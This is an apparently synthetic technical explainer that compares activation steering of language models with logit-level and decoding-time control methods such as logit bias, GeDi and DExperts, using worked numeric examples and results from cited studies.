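# Logit-level and decoding-time control of language models, compared with activation steering

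## How a language model chooses its next word, and where it can be changed

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a sampling program picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Operators often need to change how a trained model behaves. A tutoring service may need simple vocabulary, a booking system needs replies that another program can parse, and almost every operator wants a model that produces fewer insults. More training can make these changes, but Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that it is expensive, can reduce general capabilities, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes.

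Two families of methods change a language model's output without retraining it. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while it computes, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. Logit-level and decoding-time methods leave that computation unchanged and alter the scores of the possible next tokens, or the way a program uses those scores to choose text.

### One step of generation

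Suppose the text so far is "You are an". A tokeniser splits it into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as a worked example. Its vocabulary has 50,257 entries. For each token, this model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting hidden state at that position. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector the model holds for one token position at a given layer.

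The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each layer makes two additions to every hidden state. Its attention part adds information gathered from the current and earlier positions, and its feed-forward part adds the result of transforming each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running total as a residual stream. In activation steering, an engineer adds a vector to this stream, just as a layer does.

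For attention, each layer also computes a key vector and a value vector at every position. A later position compares its query vector with the keys to weight a mix of the values. No position draws on positions after it, so a new token leaves all earlier keys and values unchanged. Serving systems therefore store them in a key-value cache. Pakniyat proves that using this cache gives exactly the same result as processing the whole text again.

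Once the last layer has finished, only the final position matters for the next token. Call its last hidden state h, taken after the rescaling that most current models apply at this point. The unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, turns h into scores:

z = Wh + b

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Each is the dot product of h with that token's row of W, plus a constant from b, which many models leave out. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

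p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary

A vocabulary of four words is enough to see it work. After "You are an", let the logits be as follows.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 2 | 7.389 | 0.560 |
| idiot | 1 | 2.718 | 0.206 |
| adult | 1 | 2.718 | 0.206 |
| apple | −1 | 0.368 | 0.028 |

The exponentials add up to 13.193, and each token's probability is its exponential divided by that total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would change nothing. A gap of one point between two tokens always makes the one with the higher logit about 2.7 times as likely.

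The last step is to pick a token. The simplest method samples at random according to the probabilities, so "idiot" comes up about one time in five. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "expert". Temperature sampling divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "expert" rises to 0.785, and at 2 it falls to 0.410. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Setting k to 3 or the nucleus total to 0.9 excludes "apple".

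The program appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the result back in as the next input, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The model calculates the probabilities deterministically, and randomness enters only when the program draws a token. Pakniyat criticizes control theorists for routinely conflating the fixed pass through the layers with the random growth of the text. The distinction matters here because activation steering acts inside the pass, while logit-level and decoding-time methods act at or after its end.

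### The points of intervention

An operator can step in at five places along this path. The table follows the running example through each of them.

| Where | What the operator changes | Effect after "You are an" |
|---|---|---|
| A middle layer | Adds a vector to the hidden state there | The remaining layers produce new logits; one must run the model to learn them |
| The last hidden state | Adds a vector to h | Each logit moves by the dot product of the vector with that token's row of W |
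| The logits | Subtracts 1 from the score of "idiot" | "idiot" falls from 0.206 to 0.087, and the others rise in proportion |
| The sampling rule | Keeps the top three tokens | "apple" falls to 0 and "expert" rises to 0.576 |
| The choice among finished texts | Draws four answers and discards any with "idiot" where possible | The probabilities stay as they were; all four draws give "idiot" about 0.2% of the time |

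For the middle layer, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the steered logits as a function of h + λv. Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector (typically an average difference between hidden states with and without some behaviour), and λ is the steering strength. The function represents all the remaining layers plus the unembedding matrix. Where it is smooth, the logits change roughly in proportion to λ for small strengths, with an error that can grow as the square of λ. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to the logits of selected tokens before the softmax, so the new probabilities follow exactly from the formula above.

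Researchers group these places in several ways. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. *CARE* (2025) divides decoding-time interventions by whether they change the sampling settings, the logits or the context given to the model. Welleck and colleagues separate algorithms that work token by token from those that treat the model as a black box and select among whole or partial texts. The before-during-after scheme puts activation steering and logit changes in the same class, although the difference between them matters most in this report.

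Where a method intervenes does not by itself determine how well it works. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) tested seven training-free methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured how much each narrowed the gap in toxicity between the model's answers and those individual users had preferred. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states, narrowed the gap by 34.6%. Lowering the logits of tokens that a classifier scored as toxic narrowed it by 33.6%, and a second logit method by 28.9%. Choosing among finished answers narrowed it by 31.2% or 28.5%, depending on the distance measure. Results for the classifier-guided method varied by 8.5 percentage points across three random seeds, so these figures hardly support a ranking. Activation steering varied least, by 0.9 points. Placing text before the prompt narrowed the gap most, by 47.4%,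 though the model then did somewhat worse on factual knowledge. These results are based on 200 prompts and an automatic toxicity score.

### How far a change reaches

Suppose a logit change leads the sampler to complete "You are an" with "adult" instead of "idiot". From the next step on, the model computes the same hidden states and stores the same keys and values as the unmodified model would if a user had typed "You are an adult". The logit change influences later text only through the token chosen. Most methods repeat the change at every step, but the same limit applies each time.

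Changing even one token can alter the final text. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports an experiment that altered tokens in a partly written answer and checked whether the final text changed. Changing a single token had the most influence early in the answer and less at later positions. Changing eight tokens altered the outcome more often, but the effect also declined at later positions.

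A change to a hidden state spreads by two further routes, which Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe as vertical and horizontal in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. Vertically, a vector added at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11, and so the output of every layer above. Horizontally, those layers compute keys and values from the changed states and store them for later positions to use. The stored keys and values continue to affect later positions even if the operator stops adding the vector, and even if the steered model has so far written the same text as the unsteered one would have. Belitsky and colleagues argue that such effects can build up across layers and steps until a modest vector "oversteers" and the text deteriorates.

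Their own method acts almost entirely through the horizontal route. They run the model on the prompt, change the stored keys and values of one token once, and then let the model generate text without further changes. With a change meant to induce step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Stored states alone can evidently carry the effect of an intervention into later text.

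Unlike changes to hidden states in earlier layers, a change to the last hidden state, h, is not used by later positions, because no layer comes after it. Adding a vector v to h only shifts the logits by Wv. This has the same reach as changing the logits directly, but the operator needs access to the model's internals to do it.

### Distance from the base model

Any of these changes moves the model away from its ordinary behaviour, and some common measure of the distance is useful. The base model is the model as it behaves without the intervention. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words, it is the average, over tokens drawn from the changed distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the change has made each token. With q for the changed probabilities and p for those of the base model:

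KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) ), summed over the tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lowering the logit of "idiot" by one point gives a divergence of 0.052, using natural logarithms, and removing the word gives 0.231. The order of the two distributions matters. If p and q are exchanged, removing the word gives an infinite divergence, because the base model sometimes produces a word that the changed model never does. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

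KL divergence compares only outputs, so it applies to both families. Many decoding methods also build it into their design. Einbinder and colleagues, for instance, look for the next-token distribution with the smallest divergence from the base model's among those that satisfy a safety condition. But KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change improves the output. In the running example, "idiot" and "adult" have equal logits, so lowering either by one point gives a divergence of 0.052, even though lowering "adult" makes the insult more likely.

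### What a method can promise

Claims that a control method works may refer to any of four different promises.

The strictest form of control guarantees that certain output never appears. Welleck and colleagues distinguish controlled generation, which makes a property more likely, from constrained decoding, which requires it. A mask, which sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero, can guarantee the absence of anything that can be defined in terms of tokens. The guarantee covers only what is defined, so if the mask blocks "idiot", the model can still produce other insults.

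Other methods guarantee an improvement on average. Einbinder and colleagues use a value function, which gives the expected final score of an answer from the prompt and the text written so far. In their case, the score is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Their method discards every next token whose value is below a threshold. They prove that, for every prompt, the answers are on average at least as safe as the base model's, but an individual answer can still be unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, the guarantee for any partial answer the method can produce is only that it has at least a 50% chance of ending safely.

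Einbinder and colleagues also bound the rate of false interventions, which are changes made to answers that would have been acceptable without them. If the base model answers each prompt safely 95% of the time, then by their formula a threshold of 0.5 changes at most about 5.3% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most about 1.3%. The proof, like the one for the average, assumes the exact value function, which nobody has, and the bound can fail with a learned estimate. They therefore set the threshold on a held-out collection of safe answers, using a statistical procedure called conformal risk control. This restores the limit as long as new prompts come from the same source as the held-out ones.

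The weakest claim made for a control method, and the most common for activation steering, is that it succeeded in tests. Cai and colleagues steered three models towards simple, checkable formats. Across four ways of building the steering vector, steering for all-lower-case text worked in 79% to 89.5% of answers, but steering for a fixed closing sentence never worked. A plain instruction in the prompt succeeded at least 86% of the time on every format. The steering figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer and strength for each target on the same 200 questions they report. They advise describing such results as control observed under the tested conditions, not as a guarantee about the model.

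The same four kinds of vector produced answers without commas, one of the formats tested, in 18% to 63.5% of cases. Masking every token that contains a comma would prevent commas every time. There is no equivalent list of tokens for politeness, so a method has to rely on a learned score or on test results.

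## Steering through hidden states: how it is done and what it does to the output

Anyone can write polite and rude examples, and activation steering usually starts from texts of this kind. An engineer runs the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that lack it, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

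The difference-of-means vector v is the average hidden state for texts that show a behaviour minus the average for texts that don't. Suppose hidden states held only two numbers, and two polite texts gave (5, 1) and (3, 3) while two rude ones gave (1, 0) and (1, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v is (3, 0). The second number varies between texts, but its average is the same for both groups, so it cancels out. Adding λv with a strength λ of 1 moves a hidden state by the full difference between the averages, and a negative λ moves it away from the behaviour.

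### Examples, layer and strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 took the difference between the hidden states of two contrasting prompts. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many hand-written prompts, and in 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the writing of the prompts.

Researchers differ in which hidden states they average. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) uses 100 pairs of texts for each property and reads the hidden state at the last token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generate 500 texts for each side and average over all their tokens. For their RealControlBench tests of output formats, Cai and colleagues run the same question with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", so that the instruction is the only difference. Any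 other consistent difference between the two sets, such as length or topic, would also end up in the vector.

Most researchers add the steering vector to the residual stream at a middle or later layer, either at every token position or only at the last one. The choice of layer can determine whether steering has any effect. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found that steering typically worked in one layer or a few and had no clear effect in the others.

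Engineers usually set the strength by trying a range of values. Braun and colleagues tried eleven values, from −5 to 5. Values are hard to compare across studies because the strength multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the examples.

### How strength changes the odds

Bigelow and colleagues derive a simple rule for the effect of steering strength. They state it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model follows some concept, such as a personality trait. Log-odds are zero when p is 50%, negative when p is lower and positive when it is higher.

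The derivation assumes that a hidden state is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the amount of that concept present, and that the directions lie nearly at right angles to one another. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states, can then recover the log-odds of a concept as aβ + b. Here β is the amount of the concept's direction d in the hidden state, a is the squared length of d, and b is a constant. Adding λd raises β by λ and leaves the other concepts alone, so

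new log-odds = old log-odds + aλ

The shift in log-odds is the same for every input, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. If a model shows a trait in 2% of its answers and each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds, strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raise the rate to 13%, 53%, 89% and 98%.

To test the rule, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The statements came from five sets of 1,000, each matching a persona such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. They also placed up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Their full formula adds a term for these examples:

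log-odds = b + aλ + γN^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour. For steering strengths held out from the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The effects of steering and examples therefore add together, and near the 50% point a small change in either can reverse most answers. So a strength tuned on short prompts may have a quite different effect in a conversation that already contains many examples of the behaviour.

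The rule held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. It covers only concepts with two opposite values, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, including Phi-4-mini-instruct. The close fit is for averages over many questions, so it does not show that each input moves by the same amount.

### What too much strength does

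Taimeskhanov and colleagues study larger steering strengths in a simplified model, where the hidden state goes straight to the unembedding matrix and the trained model fits the data perfectly. Each token z has a score M(z), its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Under their assumptions, steering with strength λ multiplies each token's probability by exp(λM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to one.

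For example, suppose the text so far is "You are an" and a vector for respectful language gives "adult" a score of 1.5, "expert" 1, "apple" 0 and "idiot" −2.

| Next token | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.018 |
| adult | 0.206 | 0.369 | 0.622 | 0.982 |
| idiot | 0.206 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| apple | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "expert" first rises and then falls, although the word fits the target concept. A token's probability rises only while its score exceeds the average score of the whole distribution, and stronger steering raises that average by moving probability to high-scoring tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall in this way, that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it, and that only the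 tokens with the highest score keep rising. Moderate steering can therefore make many suitable words more likely, while strong steering concentrates probability on a few words regardless of the sentence.

Real models behave similarly, with the bump appearing for most of the tokens tracked across eleven models. In a full transformer, the logits provably approach fixed values as the steering strength grows, because the rescaling before the unembedding matrix leaves only the direction of the steering vector. In that limit, the prompt has no influence. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter", and those under a mathematics vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

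Even weak steering does some general damage to a model's predictions. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that comes next. In the simplified model, steering raises it by about ½λ² times the average variance of M. This is partly true by construction, since a model that matches its data perfectly can only get worse at predicting them. But eleven real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero on a million tokens of web text, with the error levelling off at large strengths. Because the added error grows with the square of λ near zero, halving a weak intervention halves the shift in log-odds but cuts the added error to about a quarter.

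*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain and the damage from steering on whole answers. For each question, it uses the probabilities the model gives to two matched answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Utility is the log-odds of their sum, where the sum represents the chance of a valid answer of either kind. If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If steering changes them to 0.02 and 0.001, preference rises to 3.00 and utility falls to −3.84. The target answer is now much more likely relative to its opposite, although both answers have become less likely.

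On Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose linearly at small steering strengths, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Interventions that change the model's weights instead of its hidden states produced curves of the same shape, so the trade-off also occurs without steering vectors. Xu and colleagues explain it by assuming that ordinary hidden states occupy a limited region, and that the later layers can reliably process only states near that region. A short step along v changes the preference while keeping the state near the region, but a long step moves it away. Formulas built on this assumption fit the measured curves well, which supports the explanation but doesn't show where the region lies. The utility measure is narrow because it counts a good answer in different words as a failure.

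The researchers used the analysis to design SPLIT, which trains the intervention to raise preference while preserving utility, and they report better results with it. Other methods cap the vector or apply it only when needed. For an ordinary vector, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt. They then recommend choosing the strength within that limit that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy acceptable.

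### Which behaviours respond

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, using a separate vector for each at layer 15 and strengths from 1 to 20. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell, approaching zero at the highest strengths. This is compatible with the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues, because they compared the probabilities of two fixed one-word answers, whereas a judge reads the whole text, and incoherent text no longer expresses any trait.

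Results varied greatly by type of behaviour. The table compares the average trait scores with those of the same model under a plain role instruction.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

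Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a general disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A vector can make a model sound more outgoing, but answering as Marie Curie requires facts about her life that the vector does not elicit. This is plausible, but not all of their measurements support it. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and style cues peaked highest, above personality traits, so the ranking seems to depend on how one chooses the strength. The study also used only one layer, and other behaviours may respond better at other layers.

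Steering made answers much less relevant and coherent than prompting did. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they probably include steering strengths that a careful operator would reject. They are better evidence of how easily steering can ruin an answer than of how well a well-tuned vector works. Tuning was easier when vectors were built from more examples. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors from larger sets could be applied at higher strengths before the text broke down.

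### Tests on instructions, tools and reasoning

RealControlBench, which Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, covers tasks closer to real use. It compares an unmodified model, a model with a written instruction, and up to six kinds of steering. Three of these derive a direction from averages or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Of the other three, one uses the weights of a probe, one shifts selected attention heads, and one, used only on Gemma, follows a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into more interpretable features.

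Each cell in the table gives three scores in per cent: without intervention, with an instruction, and with the best steering method for that task. Choosing the best method after seeing the scores biases the comparison in favour of steering.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a format | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
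| First decision about a tool | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Correct follow-up | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Whole conversation with tools | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Judge whether an action is safe | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

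In the tool tests, a model must call a suitable tool, request information that the call needs, or decline when no tool fits. The conversation then supplies whatever was missing, and the model must make the correct call. On Qwen3-8B, the PCA method scored higher than the instruction on the first decision (42.00% against 40.50%) but lower on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.50%). Testing only the first decision would therefore have favoured the method that completed fewer requests. A constant vector may be poorly suited to this task because the right action changes once the user has replied.

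Steering did slightly better than instructions over whole conversations on all three models. On Qwen3-8B, its lead was one point, or six of the benchmark's 600 conversations. Every method failed in roughly nine out of ten conversations or more. In the safety comparisons, the model has to classify a proposed computer command as safe or unsafe given the preceding steps. Steering had a real but modest advantage in two of these three comparisons.

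For mathematics, Cai and colleagues built vectors from the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1, a stronger model, and the tested model's own attempts. The best vector raised Qwen3-8B's score from 228 to 236 out of 280 problems. The gains did not carry over reliably to other competitions. One vector raised Llama's score from 10 to 14 out of 40 on AMC 2023, a school competition, but lowered it from 2 to 1 out of 30 on the harder AIME 2024. On Qwen3-8B, the same method left the AMC score unchanged and raised the AIME score from 3 to 8. These sets are so small that a few problems can change the percentages substantially.

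The goal of the last test is to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy. The vectors came from 64 pairs, each with a long and a short solution to the same problem. For each model, the table shows the steering method that shortened the reasoning most.

| Model | Accuracy, no change | With an instruction | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 41.5% shorter, 77.0% correct | 3.2% shorter, 81.8% correct |
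| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6% | 29.6% shorter, 47.2% correct | 22.8% shorter, 33.8% correct |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 48.4% | 38.4% shorter, 43.8% correct | 2.3% shorter, 48.4% correct |

Steering either barely shortened the reasoning or, on Llama, reduced the number of correct answers by a third. Instructions also lowered accuracy, by about three to five percentage points, but they shortened the reasoning substantially. These results give little reason to prefer a difference-of-means vector to an instruction when an operator can state the requirement in a short sentence.

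### Why the same vector fails on some inputs

An average improvement can hide failures on individual inputs. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering worked for only some behaviours, and that its effect on a single input could be negligible or the opposite of what was intended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the hidden states used to compute the vectors, testing Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-answer questions.

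Two properties of the examples predicted reliable steering. One was how closely the differences between paired examples agreed in direction. Each pair gives a difference between hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If six pairs out of ten differ by a step to the right and four by an equal step to the left, the average points weakly to the right, so adding it moves the model the wrong way in the four leftward cases. When all ten differences point the same way, the average describes each of them well.

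The other was separation along the steering direction, v. Steering is more reliable when the positive and negative examples form distinct groups along v than when they overlap. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (the correlation was −0.045), but they measured separation by the size of the average difference. Braun's measure also depends on how widely the examples scatter, since a large gap between averages is of little use if the individual examples vary even more. Braun also scored choices between two answers, whereas Bas and Novak had a judge score free text. For an operator who wants an early warning, the agreement and overlap of the examples are therefore better signs than the length of the vector.

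Rewriting the examples is unlikely to solve the problem. Braun compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. He concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to any single direction in the hidden states, so no fixed vector can represent them accurately. This contradicts the central assumption behind the log-odds rule, at least for those behaviours, and explains how the rule can fit averages closely while individual answers deviate from it.

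### What steering does well, and how to improve it

Steering is most useful for qualities of a whole text. A list of forbidden words can remove insults, but it cannot make a summary more optimistic or easier to read. Braun and colleagues steered summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers in thirteen models ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering vectors controlled sentiment, topic and readability across all the model sizes. News summaries from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an average sentiment of −0.08 under a neutral prompt. An instruction to be positive raised the average to 0.27, while a vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

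The summaries deteriorated at steering strengths above about 2. Models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events missing from the article, and then repeated words associated with it. Invented facts are more dangerous than repetition because the text still reads well. Steering degraded larger models less, but these models also followed instructions better, so steering lost its advantage over prompting. Combining steering with prompting worked best at moderate strengths. On Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching instruction shifted sentiment as far as a strength of 1.5 alone.

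The method also takes little compute once the vector exists. Steering at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B requires scaling and adding 4,096 numbers for each token, which is negligible beside the billions of operations in the forward pass. Unlike an instruction, the vector takes up no space in the prompt.

Much of the gap in control between steering and prompting may come from how researchers usually build and apply vectors. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes a model's hidden states. They had the model write an answer under an instruction, ran the same answer through it without the instruction, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard steering vector makes the same change at every token.

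Their replacement varies the change from token to token:

h becomes h + λ · g(h) · v, where g(h) = max(0, w · h + c)

The function g is a small probe that uses the current hidden state to set the amount of steering. Training adjusts v, w and c to bring the steered hidden states as close as possible to those under the instruction, using only answers in which the instruction worked. One version acts at a single layer and another at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte tested both versions on three undesirable traits (malice, flattery and invention of facts), chosen because earlier work had used them. For a fair comparison, they set each steering strength so that the text was as coherent as under prompting, then scored how strongly it showed the trait from 0 to 100.

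| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Trained vectors matched or beat the instruction on all three models. Constant vectors at every layer gave the best result on one model and came close on the others, so most of the improvement does not require a strength that varies between tokens. Training the vectors and using all layers seem to matter at least as much as varying the strength. Both require more preparation, and an operator still needs a working instruction to produce the training answers.

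Exact formats remain harder to control. With the best trained intervention, Gemma-2-9b-it followed 71.9% of a set of formatting instructions, compared with 85.7% when the instruction was in the prompt, although the intervention did slightly better than the instruction on two of the other three models. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for a single attribute cannot express. Combining the two methods again gave the strongest control. With the instruction in the prompt and a trained intervention at one layer, Gemma-2-9b-it followed 93.1% of the formats, at almost the same level of coherence.

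## Raising and lowering the scores of individual words

An operator who wants fewer insults can lower the scores of those words without changing the hidden states. The simplest way is a fixed logit bias. The operator lists tokens with a number for each, and the sampling program adds that number to the token's logit at every step.

### A fixed bias

In the running example, "idiot" has a logit of 1 after "You are an". Subtracting 3 lowers the logit to −2 and the word's probability from 0.206 to 0.013. "Expert" rises to 0.696, "adult" to 0.256 and "apple" to 0.035. "Expert" remains 2.7 times as likely as "adult" because the differences among the other logits stay the same. Subtracting from the logit cuts "idiot" to 0.013 with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model, 0.180.

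For a single biased token, the rule is the same in every context:

new odds = old odds × exp(bias)

Adding a bias of −3 to a word's score divides the word's odds by about 20. This relationship is exact for each input, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds rule for steering vectors fits average behaviour. The change in probability still depends on the starting point, so a word at 30% falls to 2%, but one at 99% falls only to 83%. The penalty therefore has little effect where the model is nearly certain, for example in the middle of a well-known quotation.

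Bonuses, by contrast, can make a word appear where it doesn't fit. Adding 3 to the score of a word with a probability of 0.01% raises that probability to 0.2%. This hardly matters at one step, but if it happens at each of 500 steps, the word will appear about once on average.

### Scores that depend on the context

A fixed bias lowers the score of "idiot" as much in the title of Dostoevsky's novel as in an insult. Two methods from 2021 use additional language models to recalculate the adjustment at every step. An and colleagues describe both and use them as baselines.

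GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, trains one extra model on labelled text. A control code tells this model which class of text to expect, such as polite or rude. At each step, GeDi compares how likely the text would be under each code if a given word came next, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. If both classes are equally likely beforehand and only the newest word counts, this is

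P(polite | word) = P(word | polite) / (P(word | polite) + P(word | rude))

GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for the word by this number, raised to a power that sets the strength. It also filters out low-scoring candidates.

DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, uses two extra models, an expert trained on text with the wanted property and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. It combines their logits with those of the base model:

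z = z_base + a(z_expert − z_anti-expert)

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment. Adding a difference of logits multiplies by a ratio of probabilities, so with a = 1, each word's new probability is proportional to its base probability times the expert's probability divided by the anti-expert's.

The "polite" and "rude" columns in the table below give invented probabilities from the extra models. GeDi uses a power of 1 and no filter, and DExperts uses a = 1.

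| Next token | Base | Polite | Rude | Fixed bias of −3 | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 0.560 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| adult | 0.206 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.256 | 0.273 | 0.309 |
| idiot | 0.206 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| apple | 0.028 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

All three methods nearly remove the insult here. But after "Dostoevsky wrote The", a polite and a rude model should both give "Idiot" a high probability. The ratio of the two probabilities would be close to 1, so GeDi and DExperts would barely change the word's probability.

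GeDi's multiplier cannot exceed 1, but the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit. If the expert assigns a word a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the anti-expert assigns it 1 in 1,000,000, DExperts makes the word 100 times as likely relative to a word to which both assign the same probability, even though the first word is improbable under both models. To keep the text fluent, DExperts adjusts only tokens that pass the base model's filter.

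Two later methods use the same subtraction for other purposes. Contrastive decoding (Li and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a small model's scores from a large model's, to favour words that only the large model prefers. Proxy tuning (2024) subtracts a small model's logits before fine-tuning from its logits afterwards, and adds the difference to a large model's logits. The large model then behaves somewhat as if it had been fine-tuned itself.

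The main drawback of these methods is that they require training extra models or running them for every token. Some newer methods replace the pair of experts with a learned value function, while others take all the scores from one model. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, runs Llama 3.1 8B with three prompts (one ordinary, one for respectful language and one for hostile language) and combines the logits with the DExperts formula. A second version drops the respectful prompt and only moves away from the hostile one.

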